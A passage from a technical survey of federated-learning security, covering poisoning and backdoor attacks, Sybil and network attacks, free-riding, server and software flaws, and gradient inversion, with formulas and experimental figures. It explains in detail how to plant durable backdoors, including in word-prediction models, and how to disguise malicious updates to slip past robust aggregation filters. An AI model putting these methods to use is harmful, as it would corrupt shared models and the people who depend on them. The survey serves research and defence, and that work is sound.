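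Such comparisons deserve some scepticism, because authors use them to justify writing another survey. Xie and colleagues also include a comparison table, and they too give their own survey full marks in every column. In 2026, P V and colleagues repeated the complaint about fragmented coverage.

The complaint has some substance. Covering both subjects in separate chapters is easier than studying how they interact, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that they do the same. They largely leave the interactions to future research, including the possibility that poisoning a model makes it easier to reconstruct honest clients' data. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues had already devoted a section in 2021 to the difficulty of protecting the model and the clients' privacy at the same time.

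## How can a malicious participant corrupt the shared model?

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker manipulates and in what the attacker wants to achieve. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, classify attacks along these two axes, which give four combinations:

| | Make the model worse in general | Plant a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the training data | Give every training example a wrong label | Add photographs of green cars labelled "bird" |
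| Manipulate the update | Send the opposite of the honest update | Train a model that contains the backdoor, then enlarge the update so that it survives averaging |

Data poisoning is usually the weaker method because the client still trains in the ordinary way, and it is hard to find false data that produces a particular harmful update. But data poisoning needs less access, since an attacker could type misleading text into a phone without changing the training software.

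Researchers disagree about whether degrading the whole model or planting a backdoor is more dangerous. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider general degradation the more severe threat because it can cripple the model completely. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, find it less interesting because the attacker gains nothing afterwards and the server will notice the poor accuracy and probably act on it. The answer depends on what the attacker wants. A company sabotaging a competitor might be satisfied with ruining the model, but a backdoor is useful only if the model performs well enough for someone to use it.

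### Flipped labels and flipped signs

In a label-flipping attack, a malicious client changes the labels on its training examples and then trains normally. In one common version, the client replaces each label $l$ with $L - l - 1$, where $L$ is the number of classes and labels start at 0. For handwritten digits, 0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8, and so on. The client can also flip only one label to cause a specific error, for instance by marking every 1 as a 7.

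A sign-flipping attack manipulates the update directly. The client computes an honest update $g$ and sends

$$g_{\text{mal}} = -\lambda g$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the attack. Suppose ten equally weighted clients would each send +0.2 for some weight. If one of them sends −0.2 instead, the average falls only from 0.2 to 0.16. If it sends −1.8 ($\lambda = 9$), it cancels the other nine and the weight does not move. With any larger $\lambda$, the weight moves the wrong way.

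In a third simple attack, a malicious client sends random noise. All three attacks take little computation and require no knowledge of the other clients. Zhang and colleagues note that aggregation rules based on robust statistics, such as the median, can effectively counter simple sign flipping and noise, although these attacks still do notable damage when the server uses only basic outlier detection.

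### Attacks that stay close to honest updates

Early designers of such rules assumed that an attacker has to make large changes to do serious harm. Baruch and colleagues showed in 2019 that small changes are enough if the attacker makes them to many weights at once. Honest clients never agree exactly on a weight, and their disagreement gives the attacker room to hide. The attacker first trains honestly on the clients it controls and uses the results to estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for each weight $j$. All its clients then send

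$$\mu_j + z\sigma_j$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which they deviate. The attacker picks $z$ so that a few honest clients will probably have even more extreme values. If the attacker controls 24 of 50 clients, it needs only two such honest clients to form a majority with its own, which puts the malicious value at the median.

A shift of this size can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the honest updates for one weight have a mean of +0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The attacker sends −0.13, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, about 7% of honest clients will send a lower value, so −0.13 does not stand out. But if 24% of clients send it, the plain average becomes −0.016, and the weight decreases when it should increase.

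Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 clients that held IID data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The team then had about 20% of the clients shift every weight by one standard deviation:

| How the server combined the updates | Relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean, which discards extreme values for each weight | 45% |
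| Bulyan, which combines Krum and a trimmed mean | 52% |
| Krum, which adopts the one update closest to its neighbours | 66% |

Plain averaging did best because the honest clients diluted the malicious values. Krum did worst because it could select a malicious update and discard everyone else's. This result does not justify using plain averaging, because a single client can control the average by sending one huge update.

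Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks for particular aggregation rules. In each round, the attacker estimates whether each weight would normally rise or fall and pushes it the other way. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker's clients send values just above or just below all the honest ones. If 20 of 100 clients send values that are too high, a rule that discards the 20 highest and 20 lowest values removes all the malicious ones, but also the 20 lowest honest ones. The remaining 60 values are all honest, but their average is too high. Against Krum, which selects an update that lies close to others, the attacker sends one harmful update and several near-copies of it.

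The attacker does not need to see the other clients' updates. In one experiment with 100 clients, an attacker used only its own clients' training to guess the direction of change for each weight, and was correct for 76% of them. The next table shows error rates when the server used the median and the attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients. The last column gives the rates when the attacker knew only its own clients' data and models.

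| Data and type of model | No attack | Random noise | Flipped labels | Designed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, logistic regression | 13% | 13% | 15% | 19% |
| MNIST digits, neural network | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing images, neural network | 9% | 12% | 12% | 21% |
| Bowel cancer tissue images, neural network | 17% | 20% | 17% | 57% |
| Breast cancer measurements, neural network | 3% | 3% | 4% | 17% |

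Krum was usually more vulnerable. When the server used it with the neural network on MNIST, the designed updates raised the error rate from 11% to 75%, while flipped labels had no harmful effect. On the tissue images, however, label flipping raised the error rate from 17% to 37% when the server used the trimmed mean.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr framed the search for a damaging update as an optimisation problem. Their attacker estimates the average honest update, then shifts that estimate as far as possible in a harmful direction without making it stand out. In the Min-Max version, the malicious update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The attacker can apply this limit without knowing which aggregation rule the server uses.

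In a test on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and a server that used the trimmed mean, accuracy without an attack was 67.7%. When the attacker could not see the honest updates, the method of Fang and colleagues reduced accuracy by 12.9 percentage points and that of Baruch and colleagues by 19.4. Min-Max reduced it by 38.7 points, and a version designed specifically for the trimmed mean reduced it by 45.0. The effect also depended heavily on the task, as the same two attacks reduced accuracy on MNIST by only 8.9 and 10.6 points.

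Non-IID data generally help attackers, because they make honest updates vary more. Fang and colleagues found that most of their attacks did more damage as the clients' data became less alike, and so did Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

These attacks are less effective when the attacker's clients take part only occasionally. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had the server pick 10 of the 50 clients in each round, the damage was smaller because many rounds included few malicious clients. A malicious client's updates can also cancel out if they push the model in different directions in different rounds, which *PoisonedFL* (2024) avoids by keeping the direction consistent. Most of these experiments also gave the attacker about a fifth of all clients, which would be a huge number of phones in a production system. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues acknowledge in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that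 the impact of poisoning on production systems is not fully understood.

### Model replacement

If a client trains on backdoored data and sends an ordinary update, the update usually has too little effect on the shared model, because averaging dilutes it and later rounds remove what remains of its effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this with model replacement. The attacker privately trains a model that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor, then sends an update large enough to replace the shared model with its own.

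Take ten equally weighted clients and a model with a single weight, which currently stands at 1. The attacker's private model has a weight of 5, so its ordinary update would be +4. Averaging would divide this by ten, so the attacker multiplies it by ten and sends +40:

| Stage of training | Attacker's update | Sum of the nine honest updates | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished | +4 | −0.3 | 1.37 |
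| Nearly finished | +40 | −0.3 | 4.97 |
| Early | +40 | +9.0 | 5.90 |

In the second row, the new weight is $1 + (40 - 0.3)/10 = 4.97$, almost exactly what the attacker wanted. The method is less accurate early in training, when honest clients are still making large changes in the same direction. Near the end, their updates are small or mostly cancel out.

In a real model, the attacker does the same for every weight. Let $G^t$ be the shared model, $X$ the attacker's private model and $n$ the number of clients in the whole federation. The server adds up the updates in a round and multiplies the sum by $\eta/n$, where $\eta$ is a step size that it chooses. The attacker therefore sends approximately

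$$\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^t)$$

In the one-weight example, $n/\eta$ is 10. In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, it was about 100.

The team tried the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The goal was to make the model classify green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes as birds. A single malicious update made the model misclassify almost all test images with the chosen feature, without reducing its accuracy on other images. Poisoned data alone failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. With repeated attempts, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and used model replacement did as well as one who controlled 20% and used only poisoned data. The backdoor test was narrow, though, because it used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs for each feature.

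An update of +40 is easy to spot among updates close to zero. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore also trained the malicious model to look normal. Training usually minimises a measure of error, called a loss. They used a combined loss,

$$\alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{ano}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on the normal task and the backdoor, $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would look to the server, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A simpler alternative is to enlarge the update only up to the limit that the server tolerates. The model then moves only part of the way to the attacker's version, but this can still be enough for the backdoor to work.

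*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) presents a related attack that enlarges only the malicious part of the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the model quickly loses the resulting backdoor, so the attacker has to take part in every round. They add that this attack changes the model's answer for one randomly chosen image, whereas theirs works for any image with the chosen feature.

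### Triggers and rare inputs

A backdoor's trigger is the input feature that activates it. An artificial trigger is something the attacker adds, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph, so the attacker has to alter each input. A semantic trigger is a feature that inputs can already have, such as a green car or the opening words of a sentence, so ordinary users can activate the backdoor without knowing. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. A semantic backdoor would let the attacker rely on existing billboards, whereas without a backdoor the attacker might have to alter hundreds of them.

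Several malicious clients can also split an artificial trigger among themselves. In the distributed backdoor attack, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their 2025 benchmark, each client trains on images that contain a different piece of the trigger pattern. One client might use a short bar at the top left, and another might use a bar beside it. The clients enlarge their updates, which averaging then combines in the shared model. The attacker later activates the backdoor with the whole pattern, which no single client used in training.

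Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, chose triggers that honest clients would rarely have in their data. They call these edge-case backdoors. Formally, every input in the attacker's set must have a probability of at most $p$ under the normal distribution of inputs, for some small $p$ greater than zero. The inputs look easy to classify, but few or no honest clients have examples that would correct the attacker's false label. In their examples, the model learned to:

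- label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks
- read handwritten 7s from a collection of historical documents as 1s
- judge positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos to be negative
- complete sentences about Athens with unpleasant words

The team planted such backdoors in models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs, handwritten characters, Reddit posts and tweets. The attacker needed to control only 0.5% to 1% of the clients. In some versions, the malicious clients only trained normally on false data. This worked when the inputs were rare enough, although earlier experiments had suggested that averaging would defeat such a simple attack. In other versions, the attacker repeatedly pulled its model back to within a fixed distance of the shared model to get around a limit on the size of updates.

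Edge-case backdoors affect few inputs, but the harm can fall on particular groups of people. In one of the team's examples, the backdoor makes a model mislabel people in traditional Cretan dress. A server that rejects unusual updates can also harm such groups by excluding their honest clients.

Wang and colleagues also proved that backdoors are hard to rule out. If adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs used in evasion attacks, can fool a model, then under mild conditions a small change to the model's weights can create a backdoor. The weight change is at most a constant times the size of the input change, and the constant depends on the case. A guarantee against backdoors would therefore require a model that resists adversarial examples, which was a major unsolved problem in 2020. They also proved that detecting backdoors is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an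 efficient method that works in every case. Some methods may still find many of the backdoors attackers actually use, because this result concerns only the worst case.

### Why backdoors fade

How long a backdoor survives training by honest clients depends partly on its trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in their CIFAR-10 experiments that a backdoor triggered by striped walls worked better than one triggered by green cars. They suspected that green cars were more similar to the honest clients' images, so those clients' updates were more likely to overwrite that backdoor.

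Their word-prediction models showed a similar pattern. Backdoors with a common opening phrase or an uncommon final word tended to fade faster. Even a weak backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", lasted more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update. This is partly because 94% of the model's weights represented individual words, and clients changed only the weights for words in their own data. If few people used the words in the trigger, few updates affected the backdoor.

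A later attack called Neurotoxin uses the same principle deliberately. In each round, most of the change occurs in a small share of the weights. The attacker finds the weights that honest clients hardly change, confines the backdoor to those, and limits the size of its update. Honest clients are then less likely to overwrite the backdoor, because their own task does not depend much on those weights.

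### Sybil attacks

All of these attacks become easier if the attacker controls more clients, and a Sybil attack provides them without the need to break into real devices. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, demonstrated the danger on MNIST with ten honest clients, each of which held images of only one digit. They added one or two false clients that held images of 1s labelled as 7s:

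| False clients | Accuracy on 1s | 1s read as 7s | Accuracy on other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 60.7% | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

The two false clients made up 17% of the federation, but they outnumbered honest clients two to one on the digit 1, because only one honest client had any 1s. Fung and colleagues explain that a targeted attack succeeds when the attacker has more influence on the chosen class than all the honest clients combined. If a hundred honest clients had held 1s, two false ones would have had little effect. The experiment therefore shows a realistic risk for rare classes and small federations, but it does not show that two false phones could do the same among thousands.

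*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, a follow-up by the same researchers, distinguishes false clients that share one dataset, those that use different datasets and those that invent updates without any data. The clients can coordinate every round, occasionally or never. They can also leave and rejoin under new names to prevent the server from linking their activity. Adding false clients gives the attacker more influence but little extra information, since they all receive the same model.

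The follow-up also introduces an attack on availability, called training inflation. A server often stops training when the model's error or the size of the updates levels off. In an experiment with ten honest clients and five false ones, the false clients kept disturbing the model so that training never met the stopping condition, which wasted the computing time of the honest clients and the server. The false clients could also reduce the disturbance gradually and let training finish when they chose, which would look less suspicious. A filter designed to remove two malicious updates per round failed to stop the five false clients. Rules that need an upper limit on the number of attackers generally have this weakness, because someone who can create clients freely can exceed the limit.

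### Newer work on durability and theory

In 2025, researchers paid more attention to what happens to a backdoor after the attacker stops taking part. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that many backdoors fade because they are too closely tied to the normal task. Some triggers only push an image across the boundary between two classes, so they can stop working when honest training moves that boundary.

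This attack changes the trigger as the model changes. The attacker first adjusts the trigger so that adding it to an image changes the model's output as much as possible. The attacker then trains its local model to associate the trigger with the chosen answer, using a penalty to keep the local model close to the shared one. The attacker repeats the process with later versions of the model and replaces the trigger when a sufficiently different one works better.

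An attacker cannot adjust words gradually, so for text the method looks for the best positions to insert rare words. Wang and colleagues compared it with six other attacks, under six defences, on four collections of images and two of written reviews. They report that the backdoors had a high success rate and lasted well, while the model stayed accurate on its main task. The method can also be added to existing attacks.

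*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general theory of which backdoors survive. It describes an attack by its deviation, $\delta$, the distance between the average update expected from honest clients and the average expected from malicious ones. A large deviation makes an attack easier to filter out or limit, while a small one makes it easier to remove afterwards by training the model a little more on clean data. A server that uses only one of these defenses is therefore still vulnerable to some attacks.

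Suppose a filter stops every attack with a deviation above 3, and further training removes every backdoor with a deviation below 1. If the server only filters, an attacker can use any deviation up to 3 that is large enough to plant the backdoor. If the server only trains further, the attacker can use any deviation above 1. If the server does both, only deviations between 1 and 3 remain, and better versions of either method could narrow that range. The team conjectures that a suitable combination can eliminate it.

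To test the theory, Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks against 13 existing defences in a federation of 20 clients. They assumed an extremely well-informed attacker that knows the aggregation rule and sees all the honest updates before sending its own. This attacker broke all 13 defences with at most four malicious clients, and some with only one. Three defences that combined filtering with further training, the best of the team's own combinations, withstood the attacker in every setting the team tried.

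The theory leaves some questions open. Two backdoors with the same deviation may last for different lengths of time if one uses weights that honest clients rarely change, as Neurotoxin does. The combined defence also requires the server to have some clean data (in one set-up, 2,000 examples, or 4% of the training data). Those examples should represent the normal task, so they might contain few of the rare inputs that an edge-case backdoor uses. Further training would then provide little direct evidence for correcting the backdoor.

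## What can go wrong on the network and at the server?

An attacker on the network can keep honest updates out of the average, and an attacker who controls the server can change the model directly. Neither has to get a disguised malicious update into the average, as a poisoning attacker does, so filtering updates does little to stop them. Slow connections and crashed servers can cause some of the same damage by accident.

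### Reading, altering and forging messages

If a federation sends its messages in plain text or with weak encryption, anyone along the route can record them. Li and colleagues explain that an eavesdropper may be able to work out private information from the models and updates in those messages. They cite a study of drones in which eavesdroppers could deduce the original data from the shared parameters.

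An attacker who relays messages between a client and the server, known as a man in the middle, can also alter them. Altering a client's update has the same effect as if that client had poisoned it, and one compromised router may carry many clients' traffic. The attacker can also impersonate either side, for example by setting up a false server that sends clients its own model and collects their updates.

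Ordinary security measures prevent most of this, but each leaves something open:

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | Outsiders reading or altering messages | Outsiders can still see who is communicating and when, and can block the traffic |
| Mutual authentication, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates | False servers, and strangers posing as a known client | Stolen keys, and known clients that are dishonest |
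| Signed updates that include the round number | Changes to an update after the client signs it, and reuse of an old update | A client can sign a false update |
| Enrolment checks before a client joins | Many false identities | Checks are hard to do for millions of phones, and an attacker may later break into an approved client |
| Device attestation, in which a device's hardware vouches for its software | Clients running a modified training program | False data given to the genuine program, and flaws in the hardware |

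These measures can establish who sent an update, whether anyone changed it on the way and which program produced it, but not whether the training data were genuine. If a hospital employee deliberately mislabels scans, the hospital's computer still has a valid certificate and runs the approved program, and the encrypted connection delivers the poisoned update to the server unchanged.

### Blocking selected clients

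An attacker can block messages without reading them. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022) that blocking a few well-chosen clients can make a model fail on one subject, even when connections are encrypted. The attacker could jam a radio signal, break into a router or hijack an internet route. They suggest censorship as one motive, since a government could use the attack to stop a word-prediction model from learning a minority language.

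The attack works because only a few clients may have much data on the subject, but the attacker first has to find them. Severi and colleagues assume that the attacker joins as an ordinary client and receives every new version of the model. The attacker tests each version on some examples of the subject and calculates how much the error has fallen:

$$L_t = \ell(f_{t-1}, D^*) - \ell(f_t, D^*)$$

Here $f_t$ is the model after round $t$, $D^*$ is the attacker's set of examples, and $\ell$ is the model's loss on them. Encryption hides the individual updates, so the attacker assigns $L_t$ as a score to every client that took part in the round and averages each client's scores over many rounds.

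Suppose the loss falls by 0.30 in a round with clients A and B, falls by 0.20 with A and C, and rises by 0.10 with B and C. The average fall is 0.25 in A's rounds, 0.10 in B's and 0.05 in C's, so the attacker blocks A.

In the experiments, the server picked 10 clients per round from a total of 60 or 100, and 15 of the clients had examples of the target class. The attacker watched for 30 rounds before blocking anyone. The table shows the final accuracy on the target class:

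| Task | No blocking | 5 chosen clients blocked | 10 chosen clients blocked | 15 chosen clients blocked | 5 random clients blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting encyclopaedia articles by topic | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Recognising clothing | 55% | 38% | 13% | 1% | 53% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 80% | 78% | 76% | 71% | 82% |

Accuracy across all classes fell by about 1% on average, so an operator who monitored only the overall figure could easily miss the attack. The attack was much weaker in the digit task because, after 30 rounds, the attacker had correctly identified an average of fewer than 5 of the 15 right clients, compared with 10 in the article task.

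The attacker also needs to observe the same clients repeatedly. If a phone takes part only twice in a month, the attacker has almost nothing to average. The attack therefore works better against small federations, unless the attacker already knows which region or network to block.

In Severi and colleagues' defence, the server scores clients as the attacker does to find those that help most with the target class, then selects them more often. In a version of the article task where accuracy started at 87%, the attack reduced it to 17%, but with the defence it reached 96%. The server has to know which class needs protection and have examples of it, and the defence does not help if the attacker blocks every client with relevant data.

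On wireless networks, an attacker can jam clients' uploads or downloads. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (2022) explains that jamming uploads keeps some clients' models from reaching the server, while jamming downloads leaves clients without the new shared model, which can prevent training from converging. The paper limits the average number of clients the attacker can jam per round, because jamming uses energy and more of it is easier to detect. Backup routes help against a compromised router but not against a jammer near the client.

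### The communication bottleneck

In *Federated Learning*, Shirvani, Ghasemshirazi and Beigzadeh (2024) repeat Mothukuri and colleagues' view that communication bottlenecks are a leading security threat. Their wording is so similar that their survey adds little independent support. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) calls bottlenecks "attacks", although the causes it lists, such as large models and limited bandwidth, require no attacker. It describes bottlenecks as infrequent but potentially severe.

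The amount of traffic is easy to calculate. If a model has $d$ weights that take up $b$ bytes each, and $K$ clients download it and upload an update of the same size, a round transfers

$$2Kdb \text{ bytes}$$

The table compares the image-recognition network from McMahan and colleagues' 2016 experiments with a hypothetical language model:

| | Image network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1,663,370 | 1 billion |
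| Bytes per weight | 4 | 2 |
| Size of one copy | 6.65 MB | 2 GB |
| Traffic per round, 100 clients | 1.33 GB | 400 GB |
| Traffic per round, 6,500 clients | 86.5 GB | 26 TB |
| Time for one upload at 10 megabits per second | 5.3 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Time for one upload at 1 megabit per second | 53 seconds | 4.4 hours |

Most phones can handle the smaller model, but 6,500 uploads in the same minute would require the server to receive about 5.8 gigabits per second. With the larger model, many phones would probably be disconnected from their charger or wi-fi before they finished.

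Compression reduces the load. Using one byte per weight instead of four cuts the image network's traffic by three-quarters, and a client can cut it further by sending only the largest changes. Compression can make the model somewhat less accurate, and it doesn't help if an attacker blocks the connection altogether.

Sending only some of the changes may also expose the server's memory to attack. Repeatedly accessing the same area of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring areas, an effect called Rowhammer. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients*, studied servers that save time by letting these partial updates write directly to memory. They trained a program to manipulate what the clients' sensors detect, so that the clients' updates kept changing the same part of the server's memory. The attacker could corrupt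 the memory this way without any access to the server.

### Slow and missing clients

If the server waits for all the selected clients, one client that never replies can stop training. With a time limit, training continues but loses the slow clients' data.

To see how this can bias the model, suppose 80 city clinics and 20 rural ones have equal amounts of data. For one weight, the city clinics' updates average +0.1 and the rural clinics' average −0.3:

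| Rural clinics that report in time | Change in the weight |
|---|---|
| 20 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.056 |
| 0 | +0.10 |

The model increasingly fits the city clinics, even though no one has tampered with the updates. An attacker could produce the same result by slowing the rural connections. Li and colleagues cite research in which attackers reduced bandwidth and delayed responses, significantly slowing training and degrading the resulting model.

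An attacker can also stall training by blocking enough clients that a round falls below its minimum. Suppose a server invites 1,300 phones and needs 1,000 to report. If 5% drop out on their own, 1,235 remain, and the attacker has to block 236 to make the round fail. Inviting more phones raises that number but wastes more of the phones' work when few drop out.

A time limit has to adapt to the network. *FeDiSa* (2023), a system for detecting cyberattacks on power grids, uses a limit of twice the average waiting time. The researchers simulated delays by making some of the grid's control systems stop responding. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, and training took less time than with FedAvg.

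However, an average can be easy to manipulate. If ten clients each take 10 seconds, the limit is 20 seconds. If one of them takes 200 seconds instead, the average rises to 29 seconds and the limit to 58. One slow client could therefore nearly triple the limit if the server keeps recalculating it. The median would be harder to shift.

In asynchronous training, the server uses each update when it arrives, so a slow client can't hold up the others. But the slow client's update may be stale, meaning the client computed it from an old version of the model. Suppose the best value for a weight is 2.5. A slow client starts from 2.0 and sends +0.5, but by the time its update arrives, other clients have moved the weight to 2.4. If the server adds the full +0.5, the weight overshoots to 2.9.

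The server can shrink stale updates, but that again reduces the influence of clients with poor connections. Fast clients, including malicious ones, can also contribute more often. *A Survey of Federated Learning* (Mahmud, Mahmud and Rahman, 2026) reviewed 98 papers from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that how to manage slow clients remains unresolved in large, unstable networks.

### Free-riding

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the free rider with the example of a client that has no data and invents updates to earn rewards. Li and colleagues use the broader term "promise breaking", which also covers clients that train on a small dataset but claim to use a large one. Clients are most tempted to cheat when data are scarce and the model is commercially valuable, as in drug development.

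The simplest free rider sends back the model it has just received. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, training still converges on average to the model the honest clients would have produced. However, free riders dilute the honest updates. If they claim a fraction $p$ of all the data, a change of $d$ from the honest clients becomes $(1-p)d$.

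Suppose honest clients alone would close half the remaining distance to the best model in each round. They would need 7 rounds to close 99% of the initial distance. With free riders, it would take 17 rounds if they claimed half the data and 90 if they claimed 90%. A free rider who wants a good model quickly therefore has a reason to claim little data, although payment based on the amount of data would give it a reason to claim more.

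Fraboni and colleagues tested this with five honest clients that trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. They added 1, 5 or 45 free riders. The final accuracy was similar every time, but with 45 free riders, the loss fell too slowly to reach its best value in a reasonable number of rounds. Accuracy stayed similar because the model reached that level early in training, so a task that needs longer training might suffer more.

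A server can easily spot a free rider that returns the model unchanged. The free rider can hide by adding random noise about as large as the change between two early versions of the model, then reducing the noise over time, as honest updates normally shrink. Fraboni and colleagues argue that filters for unusual updates will miss this because the free rider has no reason to send anything unusual. Lin and colleagues designed a detector specifically for free riders and reported that it worked well.

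The server could also test whether leaving out a client's updates makes the model worse. But an honest client whose data resemble everyone else's might appear to contribute nothing.

### Failure and misuse of the server

If a federation's only server goes down, training stops. A backup server can take over after a crash, or after an attacker floods the main server with traffic. Chen and colleagues also warn in *Trustworthy Federated Learning* that someone who compromises the server can make the model unusable. A backup that continually copies the current model would copy the damage too, so the operator also needs older versions and some way to tell which are undamaged.

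An intruder at the server can plant a backdoor by editing the weights after the averaging step, which bypasses any filter on clients' updates. Clients can compare cryptographic fingerprints of the models they receive to detect a server that sends them different versions, but this does not reveal tampering if everyone receives the same altered model. Several independently run servers could repeat the averaging and compare results, but each would need the clients' updates, which increases traffic and creates more places where the updates could leak. A malicious server can also alter the model so that clients' updates reveal more about their data, although *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) found that basic monitoring can often detect this.

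Some designs replace the server with a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. Chen and colleagues say this can reduce data tampering and model poisoning. The first benefit is clearer than the second, because a blockchain preserves poisoned updates along with legitimate ones.

The server can influence the model just by choosing which clients take part. Severi and colleagues' defence shows how strong this influence can be. If the server doubles the chance of selection for 15 of 60 clients, their share of the places rises from 25% to 50%. A dishonest server could use the same method to favour some clients or exclude others. A public random draw would make this harder, but the server could still discard a selected client's update and say it arrived late.

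### Flaws in the software

All the protections described so far depend on software that may contain mistakes. Shao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bugs in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks*, classified 1,119 bugs in 17 frameworks. That total covers bugs of all kinds, not just security holes, but public vulnerability records list several serious security holes.

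A recurring flaw involves deserialization, the step in which a server converts a received message back into objects its program can use. Some formats, including Python's pickle, allow a message to contain instructions that the server carries out during this step, which an attacker can use to run any program on the server. Filtering updates does not prevent this, because the server has to deserialize an update before it can examine it.

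NVIDIA FLARE, a widely available framework, has had this problem more than once. GitLab's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) describes a flaw that an attacker on the network could exploit without an account. GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) describes another flaw in the module that handles certificates, so the part of the system meant to establish identities could let an attacker in.

NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) describes a similar flaw, disclosed in April 2026, but this time the attacker needed an account with low privileges. Authentication would therefore keep strangers out but might not stop a dishonest participant. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. It rated another flaw disclosed the same day, NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), at 9.8. That flaw could let someone without an account bypass the access checks on FLARE's dashboard and tamper with data or shut the system down. The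 records included an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which had found no exploitation of either flaw at that point. According to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), version 2.7.2 fixed both flaws and a third.

OSV's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) describes a deserialization flaw in the server of FedML, another framework. An attacker could exploit it remotely without an account. The vendor did not respond to the report, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) lists no vendor fix or workaround. An operator can reduce the risk by allowing only known computers to connect, but that doesn't protect the server if an attacker controls one of them.

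## What do the updates reveal about participants' data?

The updates and the shared model both contain information about the training examples, so an attacker may be able to get participants' data without breaking into any system. Attackers can sometimes use this information to reproduce a photograph or a sentence exactly, but in other cases they recover nothing recognisable.

### How a gradient can contain an image

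Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error for particular examples, so the gradient depends on those examples. The link is especially direct when a neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called a bias. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, give the gradients for one such neuron and one image $x$ as

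$$\nabla_w = c\,x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_b = c$$

Here $\nabla_w$ is the gradient for the neuron's weights, $\nabla_b$ is the gradient for its bias, and $c$ measures how much the error changes when the neuron's output changes. Dividing $\nabla_w$ by $\nabla_b$ cancels $c$ and leaves $x$, the image itself.

Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and $c$ is −0.4. The gradients for the weights are −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20, and the gradient for the bias is −0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the original pixels. If the batch also contains an image with pixels 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 and the same $c$, the gradients of the two images add up, and the same division returns 0.5 for every pixel, a uniform grey.

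But mixing does not always protect the images. Many networks use neurons that switch off for some inputs, and a neuron that is off contributes no gradient. If only one image in the batch switches a neuron on, the attacker can recover that image exactly from the neuron's gradient, then subtract the image's contribution from the other neurons' gradients. For example, if one neuron responds only to image A, another to A and B, and a third to A, B and C, the attacker can recover A first, then B, then C.

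With this method, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 from one gradient of an honestly trained network. Earlier single-round attacks of this type recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's weights. The new attack needs a first layer in which every neuron is connected to every pixel and can switch off, but many image models start with a different kind of layer.

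### Membership, property and reconstruction attacks

Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Privacy*, list three kinds of attack on participants' data:

- **Membership inference** tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model only on HIV patients, anyone who learns that it used a certain person's record also learns the diagnosis.
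- **Property inference** looks for a fact about a client's dataset as a whole, such as the share of a hospital's patients who smoke.
- **Gradient inversion**, or data reconstruction, tries to recover the training examples from the updates.
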